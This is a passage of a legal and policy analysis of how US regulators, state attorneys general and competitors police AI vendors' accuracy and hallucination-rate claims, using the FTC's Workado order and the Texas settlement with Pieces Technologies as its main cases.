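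On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025.

### Which products need proof before sale

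The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. Before selling one, a company usually has to show that it is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, though many low-risk devices are exempt. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions. The software must:

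1. not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as patient records or guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. let that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria does not have to satisfy the FDA's device requirements before or after sale (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

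On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation and now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. It took a similar approach to certain prediction software and withdrew separate guidance on clinical evaluation, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Such a policy protects a vendor less than an exclusion by Congress, because the agency can reverse it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

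A scribe that only drafts a record generally isn't regulated as a device, because it recommends nothing. If it starts suggesting diagnoses, it has to meet the four conditions to remain excluded. A tool like OpenEvidence has a good case for exclusion when it serves doctors and shows its sources. Software that reads scans is a device. A sepsis alarm is harder to exclude, because staff may have to act before they can review the basis for the alert. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. A hospital should ask the vendor which exclusion or enforcement policy it relies on.

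The fourth condition relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who reads the cited studies can discover that they do not support the advice, but may not learn from them that the software omitted a test or treatment.

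## What the US Federal Trade Commission requires as proof

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an accuracy claim by showing either that it is false or that the vendor lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The second is often easier to show, because the FTC does not have to measure the product's error rate itself. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a hallucination rate. The closest is its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate based on a test that used a different kind of text. Workado had to stop making the claim and tell its customers why, but it did not have to pay anything.

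### When a claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions:

1. The seller says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead customers.
2. A customer acting reasonably in the circumstances could be misled.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or how they use it.

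The FTC does not have to find a customer who was misled. It also presumes that express claims are material, since companies rarely pay to advertise things their customers don't care about. A dispute over "98% accurate" would therefore mostly be about what the claim means and whether it is true or supported.

If reasonable customers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. LexisNexis could not defend "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" just by showing that the narrow reading is true. The FTC would have to show that lawyers could reasonably read the phrase more broadly, because it judges advertising aimed at an educated group by what that group knows. That standard could help either side, since lawyers notice words like "linked" but also expect a citation to support its sentence. The FTC sometimes needs outside evidence, such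 as a survey, to prove an implied meaning, and it might well need such evidence here.

Accurate text further down the page may not correct a false headline, because many reasonable customers read only the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct it either. LexisNexis's launch announcement of October 2023 may have this problem, because it qualified its "hallucination-free" headline only further down.

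The FTC generally ignores puffery that ordinary customers do not take seriously. But it rejected that defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. The FTC is also slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them soon loses customers. Professional AI tools, by contrast, are expensive and, as Paul Weiss found, hard to judge.

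### Evidence before the claim

In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. A vendor that publishes a guessed error rate therefore breaks the law even if the guess is right. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none.

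The evidence a vendor needs depends first on what its advertisement claims to have. A vendor that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the support it advertises. The same applies to support that the advertisement only implies. A figure as precise as 98.3% arguably implies that somebody ran a test, so a vendor would struggle to defend it with its engineers' opinion.

If the advertisement implies no particular level of support, and nothing else shows what customers expect, the FTC weighs six factors:

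- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For a legal research tool, several of these factors favour requiring a proper test. A false claim can lead a lawyer to cite overruled law, and a large publisher can afford to have experts grade a few hundred answers. Testing a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 outputs is very expensive, because it means checking 300,000 outputs. That expense should not excuse a vendor from the test, because the vendor could instead advertise the rate that its actual test supports.

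The policy sets no minimum sample size. If a detector classifies 196 of 200 texts correctly, its measured accuracy is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99%. The vendor could fairly claim "98% in a test of 200 texts", but an unqualified "98% accurate" would be much harder to defend if the real rate turned out to be 95%.

Tests that a vendor runs after publishing the claim have limited value. A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy in January without evidence has broken the law, even if a good test in June finds 96%. The FTC may, however, decide that a case is not worth bringing, or seek a narrower order. It may also use later tests to judge whether apparent gaps in the vendor's original evidence matter, but it will not let the vendor build an entirely new justification after the fact. If the charge is that the claim was false, the date of the evidence does not matter.

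The rule on evidence is particularly useful against vendors that restrict outside testing. The FTC can request a vendor's evidence in an informal letter or compel it with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Law firms and university researchers lack these powers. But the FTC rarely makes these investigations public before they end, so the lack of a known case doesn't show that a vendor's claim has passed an inspection.

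### Business customers

Section 5 also protects companies that buy products for their own use. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), a law firm's review of the FTC's campaign against misleading AI claims, advises vendors that the same standards of deception and evidence apply when the customer is a sophisticated business.

Recent cases support this. Lawyers use "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI, and DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 such FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to businesses. Fleischaker reports more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two law firms are evidently counting different things, but both counts are small compared with the number of companies selling AI.

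The May 2026 case involved Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which had told small businesses that an AI tool could target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that no such tool was in use and that the firms were reselling email lists at a markup. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the firms to pay $930,000 in total.

The FTC charged the two smaller firms with supplying Cox with the marketing materials that misled its customers. A company that supplies a language model to a legal vendor could face the same charge if it also provides slides that overstate the model's accuracy and the vendor shows them to law firms.

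### How Workado arrived at 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold its AI-text detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it advertised the tool's accuracy from at least November 2022 until about June 2024 and offered a $49 monthly subscription from September 2023 to August 2024. It claimed that the detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard had written a text. It also said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

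Workado's model was a free download that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. Workado did no training of its own. The students had trained the model on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard.

The students tested the model properly and published the results. They kept the training texts out of the tests and measured accuracy separately for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results. On non-academic text, which is what its customers mostly submitted, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. The model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts in that category. Workado did not run its own test on marketing copy.

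The claim therefore failed because the test did not match the use, even though people outside Workado had run the test and the number was real. A legal vendor would make the same mistake if it tested its tool on bar exam questions and advertised the score to firms that handle tax disputes.

The FTC was careless with the numbers too. Its settlement announcement said that independent testing had found an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general-purpose content, and quoted Chris Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, as saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model detected, and its overall accuracy was 74.5%. If both figures come from one test in which half the texts were AI-written, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would have got only half of them right. The FTC's complaint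 was more careful, comparing the tool to a coin toss only for AI-written marketing text. Even at 74.5%, the tool was far less accurate than Workado claimed.

The FTC brought a single charge, that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported. The complaint also quotes Workado calling its detector "one of the most trusted in the industry", but the charge does not cover this, probably because "trusted" is usually puffery. The complaint includes the false description of the training data as background, not as a separate charge.

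### What Workado has to do

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, requires any claim the company makes about how well a product detects AI-generated content to be non-misleading and supported by "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated it objectively, and the profession must generally accept it as yielding accurate results. If professionals would expect scientific evidence, Workado must have it.

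The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence. A company therefore cannot choose its best score and ignore the rest, as Workado had done with the students' results. Workado needs the evidence every time it repeats the claim, so it could not safely leave an old accuracy figure on its website after replacing the model.

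The order then lists the test records that Workado has to keep:

- the testing protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the methods and metrics
- the test data
- where the data came from, and how many examples of each kind it contained
- how the company processed the test data, and how this differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps it took to keep training examples out of the test
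- why the test data suited the way customers would use the product
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables showing how many items of each kind the tool got right and wrong

This is a good list for a buyer to send to any AI vendor. The confusion matrix would have shown the difference between 74.5% and 53.2%, and Workado would have found it hard to explain in writing why academic abstracts suited marketing customers. Workado must also keep tests and complaints that cast doubt on its claims.

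Workado had to email everyone who had subscribed to its detection products. The prescribed message repeats the 98% claim and continues, "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." It omits the 74.5% and 53.2% figures and does not say that the model was trained only on academic abstracts. It offers no refund and ends with the company's hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". A subscriber who had accused somebody of using AI would learn that the 98% figure lacked proof, but not how unreliable the result was.

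The order lasts at least 20 years and covers only products that detect AI-generated content. An unsupported claim by Workado about a writing tool could violate Section 5 but would not breach the order.

### Third-party testing and the missing duty to publish

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to go further and make Workado submit its algorithms to independent testing (EPIC, 2025). It argued that the company should make no marketing claims about its AI without such verification. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and for Workado to disclose on its website how effective its detectors are and tell customers that they could cancel.

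The FTC declined all of this, replying that independent tests could form part of a company's evidence, but that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. This is defensible, because the students who tested the model were already independent of Workado, and a second outside test of academic abstracts would not have helped. Workado lacked a test on the kind of text its claim covered, and the order now requires one if it wants to advertise accuracy on that text. EPIC has the better argument about trust, since outsiders cannot see the records and the FTC is unlikely to inspect them often.

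Even a careful reader can easily mistake what a percentage measures. EPIC's letter says that Epic, the medical records company, advertised 76–83% accuracy for its sepsis model and that a study found about 63%, but those figures are areas under the curve, not percentages of correct predictions.

Requiring Workado to publish its evidence would have addressed part of EPIC's concern, and the FTC told the public that the settlement included this requirement. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a provision requiring Workado to post a statement of its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. But neither the proposed order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), nor the final one contains such a provision. Both refer to a missing provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The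 FTC probably removed the requirement before it announced the settlement and forgot to correct the analysis and the cross-reference.

So the proposed and final orders are the same on this point, and anyone who read only the official analysis would have thought the settlement stricter than it was. Unfortunately, a university can't look up Workado's evidence before buying, as the missing provision would have allowed. It has to ask Workado, which may not answer.

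### DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv

Sayyed (2026), a comment to the FTC published by the think tank TechFreedom, groups Workado with three earlier cases about the performance of AI products. The FTC announced all three between September and December 2024.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human lawyer | The company had not tested whether the output matched a lawyer's | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and a ban on such claims without evidence |
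| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition was among the most accurate available and had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked evidence for either claim | A ban on such claims without competent and reliable tests; no payment |
| Evolv | Its security scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless items | The scanners missed weapons in schools and stopped people carrying harmless items | A ban on misrepresentations, and a right for some schools to cancel their contracts; no payment |

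The DoNotPay case is the most relevant to legal AI, although the company sold to consumers and small businesses, not law firms. The FTC relied on the company's failure to compare its documents with a lawyer's work or have lawyers check them, and did not have to show how often the documents were wrong. A vendor that advertises answers as good as an associate's would need to have compared the two, and a score from a benchmark that did not also test lawyers would not provide that comparison.

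The right to cancel in the Evolv settlement is probably worth more to a professional customer than a small refund. A hospital or law firm that signed a three-year contract because of a false accuracy claim mainly wants to get out of the contract.

### Why companies often pay nothing

Before 2021, the FTC regularly sued in federal court and won refunds for customers in the same case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had relied on, Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, allows injunctions but not monetary relief. DLA Piper explains that when a company has broken only Section 5, the FTC now has to win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court to get refunds. In the second case, it also has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is hard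 when the original charge was that the company lacked a good enough test.

The FTC can get money more directly when a company has broken one of its specific rules. The largest sums in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) are an $18 million judgment against Air AI and a partly suspended $15.7 million judgment against FBA Machine. Both cases involved promises of income from business opportunities, which have their own FTC rule. No equivalent rule covers the accuracy of professional software.

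A company can still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay and Cox did. Workado did not have to pay, although a customer who had subscribed for the whole period would have lost up to about $590. Penalties apply only if a company breaches a final order, and can reach $53,088 per breach, so Workado has a strong reason to be careful in future. The order does little to discourage other companies, which can advertise an untested figure and expect, at worst, to be told to stop.

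Enforcement is also slow. Workado stopped advertising the 98% figure around June 2024, the FTC announced the settlement in April 2025, and the order became final that August. By then, a typical AI vendor would have replaced its model at least once.

### Rytr and the case for narrower enforcement

In December 2025 the FTC took the unusual step of cancelling its settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews, among other things. Under its previous leadership, the FTC had alleged that the tool gave users the means to deceive people, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for their accuracy. Rytr had agreed in the settlement to stop offering the review service.

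According to DiResta, the FTC changed its mind because it concluded that the complaint against Rytr described no violation, so the order gave the public no benefit and unduly burdened innovation. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that customers would use the tool to break the law. The FTC relied on an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, who had objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". The Trump administration had also told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

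The opposing argument is that false reviews harm people who never dealt with Rytr, and that the FTC cannot realistically pursue every user who posts them. EPIC made a related argument in the Workado case. It wanted the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, because customers could not reasonably avoid paying for a tool that did not work as promised. The FTC replied that it uses its unfairness power when the facts call for it, and did not add an unfairness charge.

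The Rytr decision changes very little for accuracy claims, and it would not much help a vendor accused of inventing an error rate. Rytr's customers might have deceived others, whereas Workado itself deceived its customers about its product. The FTC approved the final Workado order by a 3–0 vote a month after the AI Action Plan appeared, which suggests that its current leadership sees no conflict between the order and the plan.

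Under the narrower approach, a vendor that sells an unreliable tool but does not say how accurate it is may face no charge, even if a vendor with a better tool is charged for exaggerating. The 1983 statement partly closes this gap by treating the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose. But the FTC would then have to prove what level of accuracy makes a legal or medical tool fit, and no agency or court has set one.

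### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement about deliberate inaccuracy in AI output. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's main target is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to make companies change their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such a statute to the extent that the two conflict.

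Under the legal theory DiResta explains, customers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for the truth because companies present them as designed to give the best output that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers the output towards another goal therefore misleads customers, even if it never explicitly promised neutrality. It can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure must be clear and prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough.

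Most of the comments on record from advocacy groups oppose the FTC's proposed policy. EFF (2026), writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argues that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC has no authority to override state AI laws in this way. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the policy. According to NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the FTC wrongly assumes that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. This objection is serious because a model that makes more mistakes about one group of people can become more accurate when its developer corrects the bias.

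Others partly agreed. The Cato Institute shares the concern that some state laws threaten free speech, but urges the FTC to be restrained about its own powers. Sayyed accepts that the FTC may pursue express, checkable claims about AI, but disputes the theory that companies have implicitly promised unsteered answers. That theory seems the weakest step in the FTC's argument, since it depends on what millions of users understand from general marketing, and a survey might show that they expect many different things.

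The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out.

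The proposal deals only briefly with ordinary errors. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not think that hallucinations "in and of themselves" raise a Section 5 issue, but misrepresenting how likely they are could still be deceptive. The FTC could try its new theory on a legal research company that secretly makes its tool favour the company's own treatises over better sources. But it needs only the rules of 1983 and 1984 to act against a company that advertises a 2% error rate when the real rate is 10%, and those rules apply whether or not it adopts the proposed statement.

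## State attorneys general and the Texas settlement over a hallucination rate

A Texas settlement of September 2024 appears to be the only government action so far over an advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, which sells note-drafting software to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed to explain any such figure in future, but denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. At least three states have since sued OpenAI over broader claims about safety or reliability.

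### Who can use state law

Every state has a consumer protection statute that its attorney general can enforce. Most resemble the federal ban on deceptive practices, but many let the state seek a penalty for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do.

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. The attorney general can demand documents and sworn testimony before suing (Bracewell and Syed, 2026, *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*). The state argues that it need not show that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it. Bracewell and Syed, whose firm represented Google against Texas, consider this reading expansive. When the attorney general sues, the act directs courts to follow federal interpretations of the FTC Act where possible, so the federal rule that advertisers need evidence before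 they make a claim should carry weight in Texas.

The Texas Legislature's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025) allow a court to impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation and order the company to stop.

Smaller businesses can sue under the Texas act themselves, but many of the largest buyers of professional AI cannot. *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.45* defines consumers to include partnerships and corporations, but excludes any business that has assets of $25 million or more, or that belongs to a company of that size. A ten-lawyer firm would usually qualify, while a large private hospital would not. A county hospital might qualify regardless of size, because the definition separately covers the state's agencies and subdivisions.

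A private buyer must also prove more than the state. It must show that the vendor used a deceptive practice listed in the act, and that the buyer relied on the deception and suffered a loss as a result. The list includes claiming that a service has characteristics or benefits it lacks, which would cover a false accuracy figure. A buyer that wins can recover its legal fees and its economic loss, or up to three times that loss if the vendor acted knowingly.

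The act also exempts claims arising from a written contract worth more than $100,000 if the buyer had its own lawyer in the negotiations. The exemption begins "Nothing in the subchapter shall apply", so a vendor could try to use it against the attorney general as well as against buyers. *H.B. No. 4564*, introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025, proposed limiting the exemption to private suits.

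Other states' rules differ. Massachusetts lets one business sue another under its statute, while New York courts require a private plaintiff to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers generally. Florida's act protects "legitimate business enterprises" as well as the public. It allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A vendor that advertised a rate it had never measured would struggle to argue that it could not have known the claim was deceptive.

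### What Pieces advertised

Pieces, based in Dallas, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's Office (2024) said in its settlement announcement that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes the company as saying that the product drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A hospital could easily infer from this that the notes needed little checking.

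According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2024), the company's website gave a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the 100,000 refers to. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The claim would allow up to about 54 severe hallucinations if the company was counting summaries, or up to about 2,160 if it was counting statements and each summary had 40.

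The word "severe" matters even more. Pieces had developed its own system for grading hallucinations by severity. A company that counts only the worst errors can report a tiny rate even when its notes often contain mistakes, as the graded notes from the University of California, Davis, showed.

### The allegations and the denial

Attorney General Ken Paxton's office said that Pieces had made "false and misleading statements" about the accuracy and safety of its products. It was more cautious about the figures, calling them "likely inaccurate" and saying they "may have deceived hospitals". It did not announce a measured error rate or describe a test that contradicted the company's figures. In the settlement document, the state alleged only that the claims "may have violated" the act.

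Pieces said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. In a statement published in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it made three main points:

- The agreement dealt only with how the company reported hallucination rates. It did not mention the safety of the products, and there was no evidence of any risk to the public.
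- The industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, so Pieces had spent several years building one.
- The agreement was not a financial settlement and carried no penalty.

The second point is a fair reason for Pieces to invent its own categories. But it also makes the state's main demand more reasonable, because a hospital could not look up what "severe" meant in a published standard. The first point is weaker because a severe hallucination is presumably one that could seriously harm a patient, so a claim about how rarely such hallucinations occur is also a claim about safety.

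### What Pieces agreed to do

The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that the state files in court. A judge approves it without a trial on the allegations. Under the Texas act, a company that signs an assurance does not admit a violation, but breaking it later counts as initial evidence of a violation, which the company would have to rebut.

Pieces accepted these duties:

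1. When it advertises a metric or benchmark for the output of its generative AI, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated.
2. It must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products' features, testing or appropriate use.
3. It must not mislead customers or users about its products' accuracy or purpose, how it tests and monitors them, how it defines its metrics, or what data it used to build them.
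4. It must disclose financial arrangements with people who promote or endorse its products.
5. It must give current and future customers documentation of harmful uses and misuses that it knows about or reasonably could know about. The documentation has to cover the kinds of data and models behind the product, its intended use, the training that staff need, its limitations and the risks to patients. It also has to help users to monitor the output for patterns of inaccuracy.

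Singer and colleagues suggest that buyers of other AI products can turn these terms into questions for the vendor. The first duty is the most useful source of questions. A hospital could ask who decides whether a hallucination is severe, what the rate's denominator is, and whether the vendor counts hallucinations before or after clinicians correct the notes.

The first duty is weaker than Paxton's office made it sound when it described the duty as a promise by Pieces to "accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy". Pieces has to explain any figure it advertises, but it can comply by advertising none, in which case hospitals learn nothing about its error rate. The fifth duty applies whether or not Pieces advertises a figure, but it only requires Pieces to describe the product's limitations, not measure them.

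The FTC requires Workado to hold good evidence for its claims but not to publish it. Under the Texas settlement, Pieces must tell readers of its advertisements how it produced a figure, but it doesn't have to submit to an independent test. A buyer would want a vendor to meet both requirements.

The assurance lasts five years, until September 2029, unless it ends early. Pieces said the attorney general could rescind it after one year if the company asked. The Workado order lasts at least 20 years.

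### Why the settlement carried no fine

Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) points out that Texas could have asked a court for penalties. The total would have depended almost entirely on how the court counted violations. The maximum would have been $40,000 if the court counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, and $54 billion if it counted one for each of the 5.4 million summaries, though no court would have imposed that much. This uncertainty gives the state a strong position in negotiations. Texas settled with Meta for $1.4 billion in 2024 and with Google for $1.375 billion in 2025, in cases that combined deception claims with allegations about personal data.

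The act also lets the attorney general make repaying customers a condition of an assurance. This assurance gave the hospitals that bought Pieces' software no refund and no new right to cancel their contracts.

A company can have good reasons to accept such terms even if its claims are true. Fighting the case would have been expensive and kept the allegations in the news, while the assurance mostly required Pieces to describe its products honestly. A company with no evidence for its figure would have had the same reasons and more, so we can infer very little about Pieces' real error rate from its decision to sign.

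A proper test could have shown whether the advertised rate was accurate. It would have required about 300,000 outputs, and Pieces had generated many times that number, but neither side published such a test. The rate may have been right, slightly wrong or wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The settlement is better evidence of what a state can do with existing law. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* calls it the first state attorney general settlement over deceptive marketing of AI software, and notes that Texas did not need new legislation. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* emphasises that the company sold to other businesses. Hospitals too large to sue under the act can evidently still complain to the attorney general.

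But no judge had to decide whether the figure was deceptive, so another vendor can contest every part of the state's theory. A vendor from outside Texas can also challenge the court's jurisdiction. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court accepted that argument from Google, whose employees had directed the disputed statements from outside the state. Pieces, a Dallas company, could hardly have argued this. A vendor that advertises only on a national website might succeed with the same argument, but one that sent a salesperson to a Houston hospital probably would not.

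### Whether other states have followed

No other state appears to have acted over a stated hallucination rate. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, July 2026), a survey by three lawyers, advises companies to substantiate accuracy claims before making them, but the state actions it describes concern other problems. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI over chatbots that claimed to be licensed psychiatrists. In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to major AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", mainly out of concern for children and other vulnerable users.

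Florida has come closest, with its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI. The state alleges that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as reliable and capable of complex tasks while knowing that it often gives false information. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT being used on farms and in family businesses do not disclose that it makes mistakes. Most of the complaint is about violence, suicide and harm to children.

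The accuracy part of Florida's case looks harder to prove than a case about a specific advertised figure. OpenAI can argue that "Ph.D. level experts" is puffery, and Florida does not identify an advertised error rate that turned out to be wrong. Florida's main statistic, that about 45% of answers about world events contained errors, comes from a study of several chatbots, so it is not ChatGPT's own rate. It also doesn't measure how well ChatGPT does the farming and business tasks in the advertisements. Florida's stronger argument is about omission, since a company that shows its product handling a customer's accounts arguably ought to mention that the product can make mistakes with them.

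Two other suits against OpenAI are less relevant here. In November 2026, California accused the company of misleading the public and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Arizona's suit also concerns safety, as the title of *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* (Arizona Attorney General's Office) indicates.

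In December 2025 Texas also sued Epic, mainly for anticompetitive conduct, and added a deception claim about Epic's advertising and dealings with hospitals and other healthcare providers. Bracewell and Syed note that the state never mentions consumers in this part of the suit. If a court accepts the claim, the ruling would support using the act on behalf of hospitals that bought an AI product because of a false accuracy figure.

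New AI statutes have added little protection for professional buyers. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, defines a consumer as a resident acting "only in an individual or household context" (Texas Legislature, *Business and Commerce Code*), which excludes a doctor or lawyer using a tool at work. California and Washington have passed laws that require providers of widely used AI systems to disclose which content is AI-generated. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) warns that such laws could lead to suits under older consumer statutes. A false disclosure about the origin of content might well be deceptive, but these laws do not require vendors to publish an error rate.

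Many attorneys general want to keep their power to act on AI accuracy claims. In April 2024, before the Texas settlement, Massachusetts warned companies that claiming an AI system is as accurate as a person, without testing it, could be deceptive. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and 20 others urged the FTC to drop its proposed statement on accuracy in AI. They agreed with the FTC that customers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold companies to them, but disputed that the FTC could override state law with a policy statement. They also pointed out that Colorado had already repealed and replaced the AI act the FTC was criticising.

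The attorneys general also objected to the FTC's view that hallucinations do not in themselves raise a legal issue. The FTC reasons that hallucinations result from the limits of the technology, not from a choice to mislead. The states replied that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that any that remain could then result from design choices. On that argument, a vendor that left avoidable errors in its product might break the law even if it never advertised an accuracy figure. The states made this argument only in a footnote, and it would be hard to apply because a court would have to decide which errors the vendor could reasonably have prevented.

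## Suits by competitors and investors, and the advertising industry's own review

A competitor can sue over a false accuracy claim under the federal Lanham Act, but a misled customer cannot. The competitor normally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the vendor lacked evidence. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own review body, also makes the advertiser produce its evidence. It has ruled on several AI performance claims since 2025, though apparently not on a hallucination rate. Investors can also sue, but they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

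### What a competitor must prove

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act covers "commercial advertising or promotion" that misrepresents a product's nature, characteristics or qualities. Courts generally ask the competitor to prove five things:

1. The vendor made a false or misleading statement of fact about its own product or someone else's.
2. The statement deceived a substantial part of its audience, or tended to.
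3. It was likely to influence purchases.
4. The vendor made it in interstate commerce, which is easy to show for software sold online.
5. The competitor has lost sales or reputation as a result, or is likely to.

A vendor's website counts as advertising, but a remark in a single sales meeting may not, because courts usually look for statements that reached a substantial part of the market. The act may therefore not cover the boldest claims if, as LLRX suspects, salespeople make them in person.

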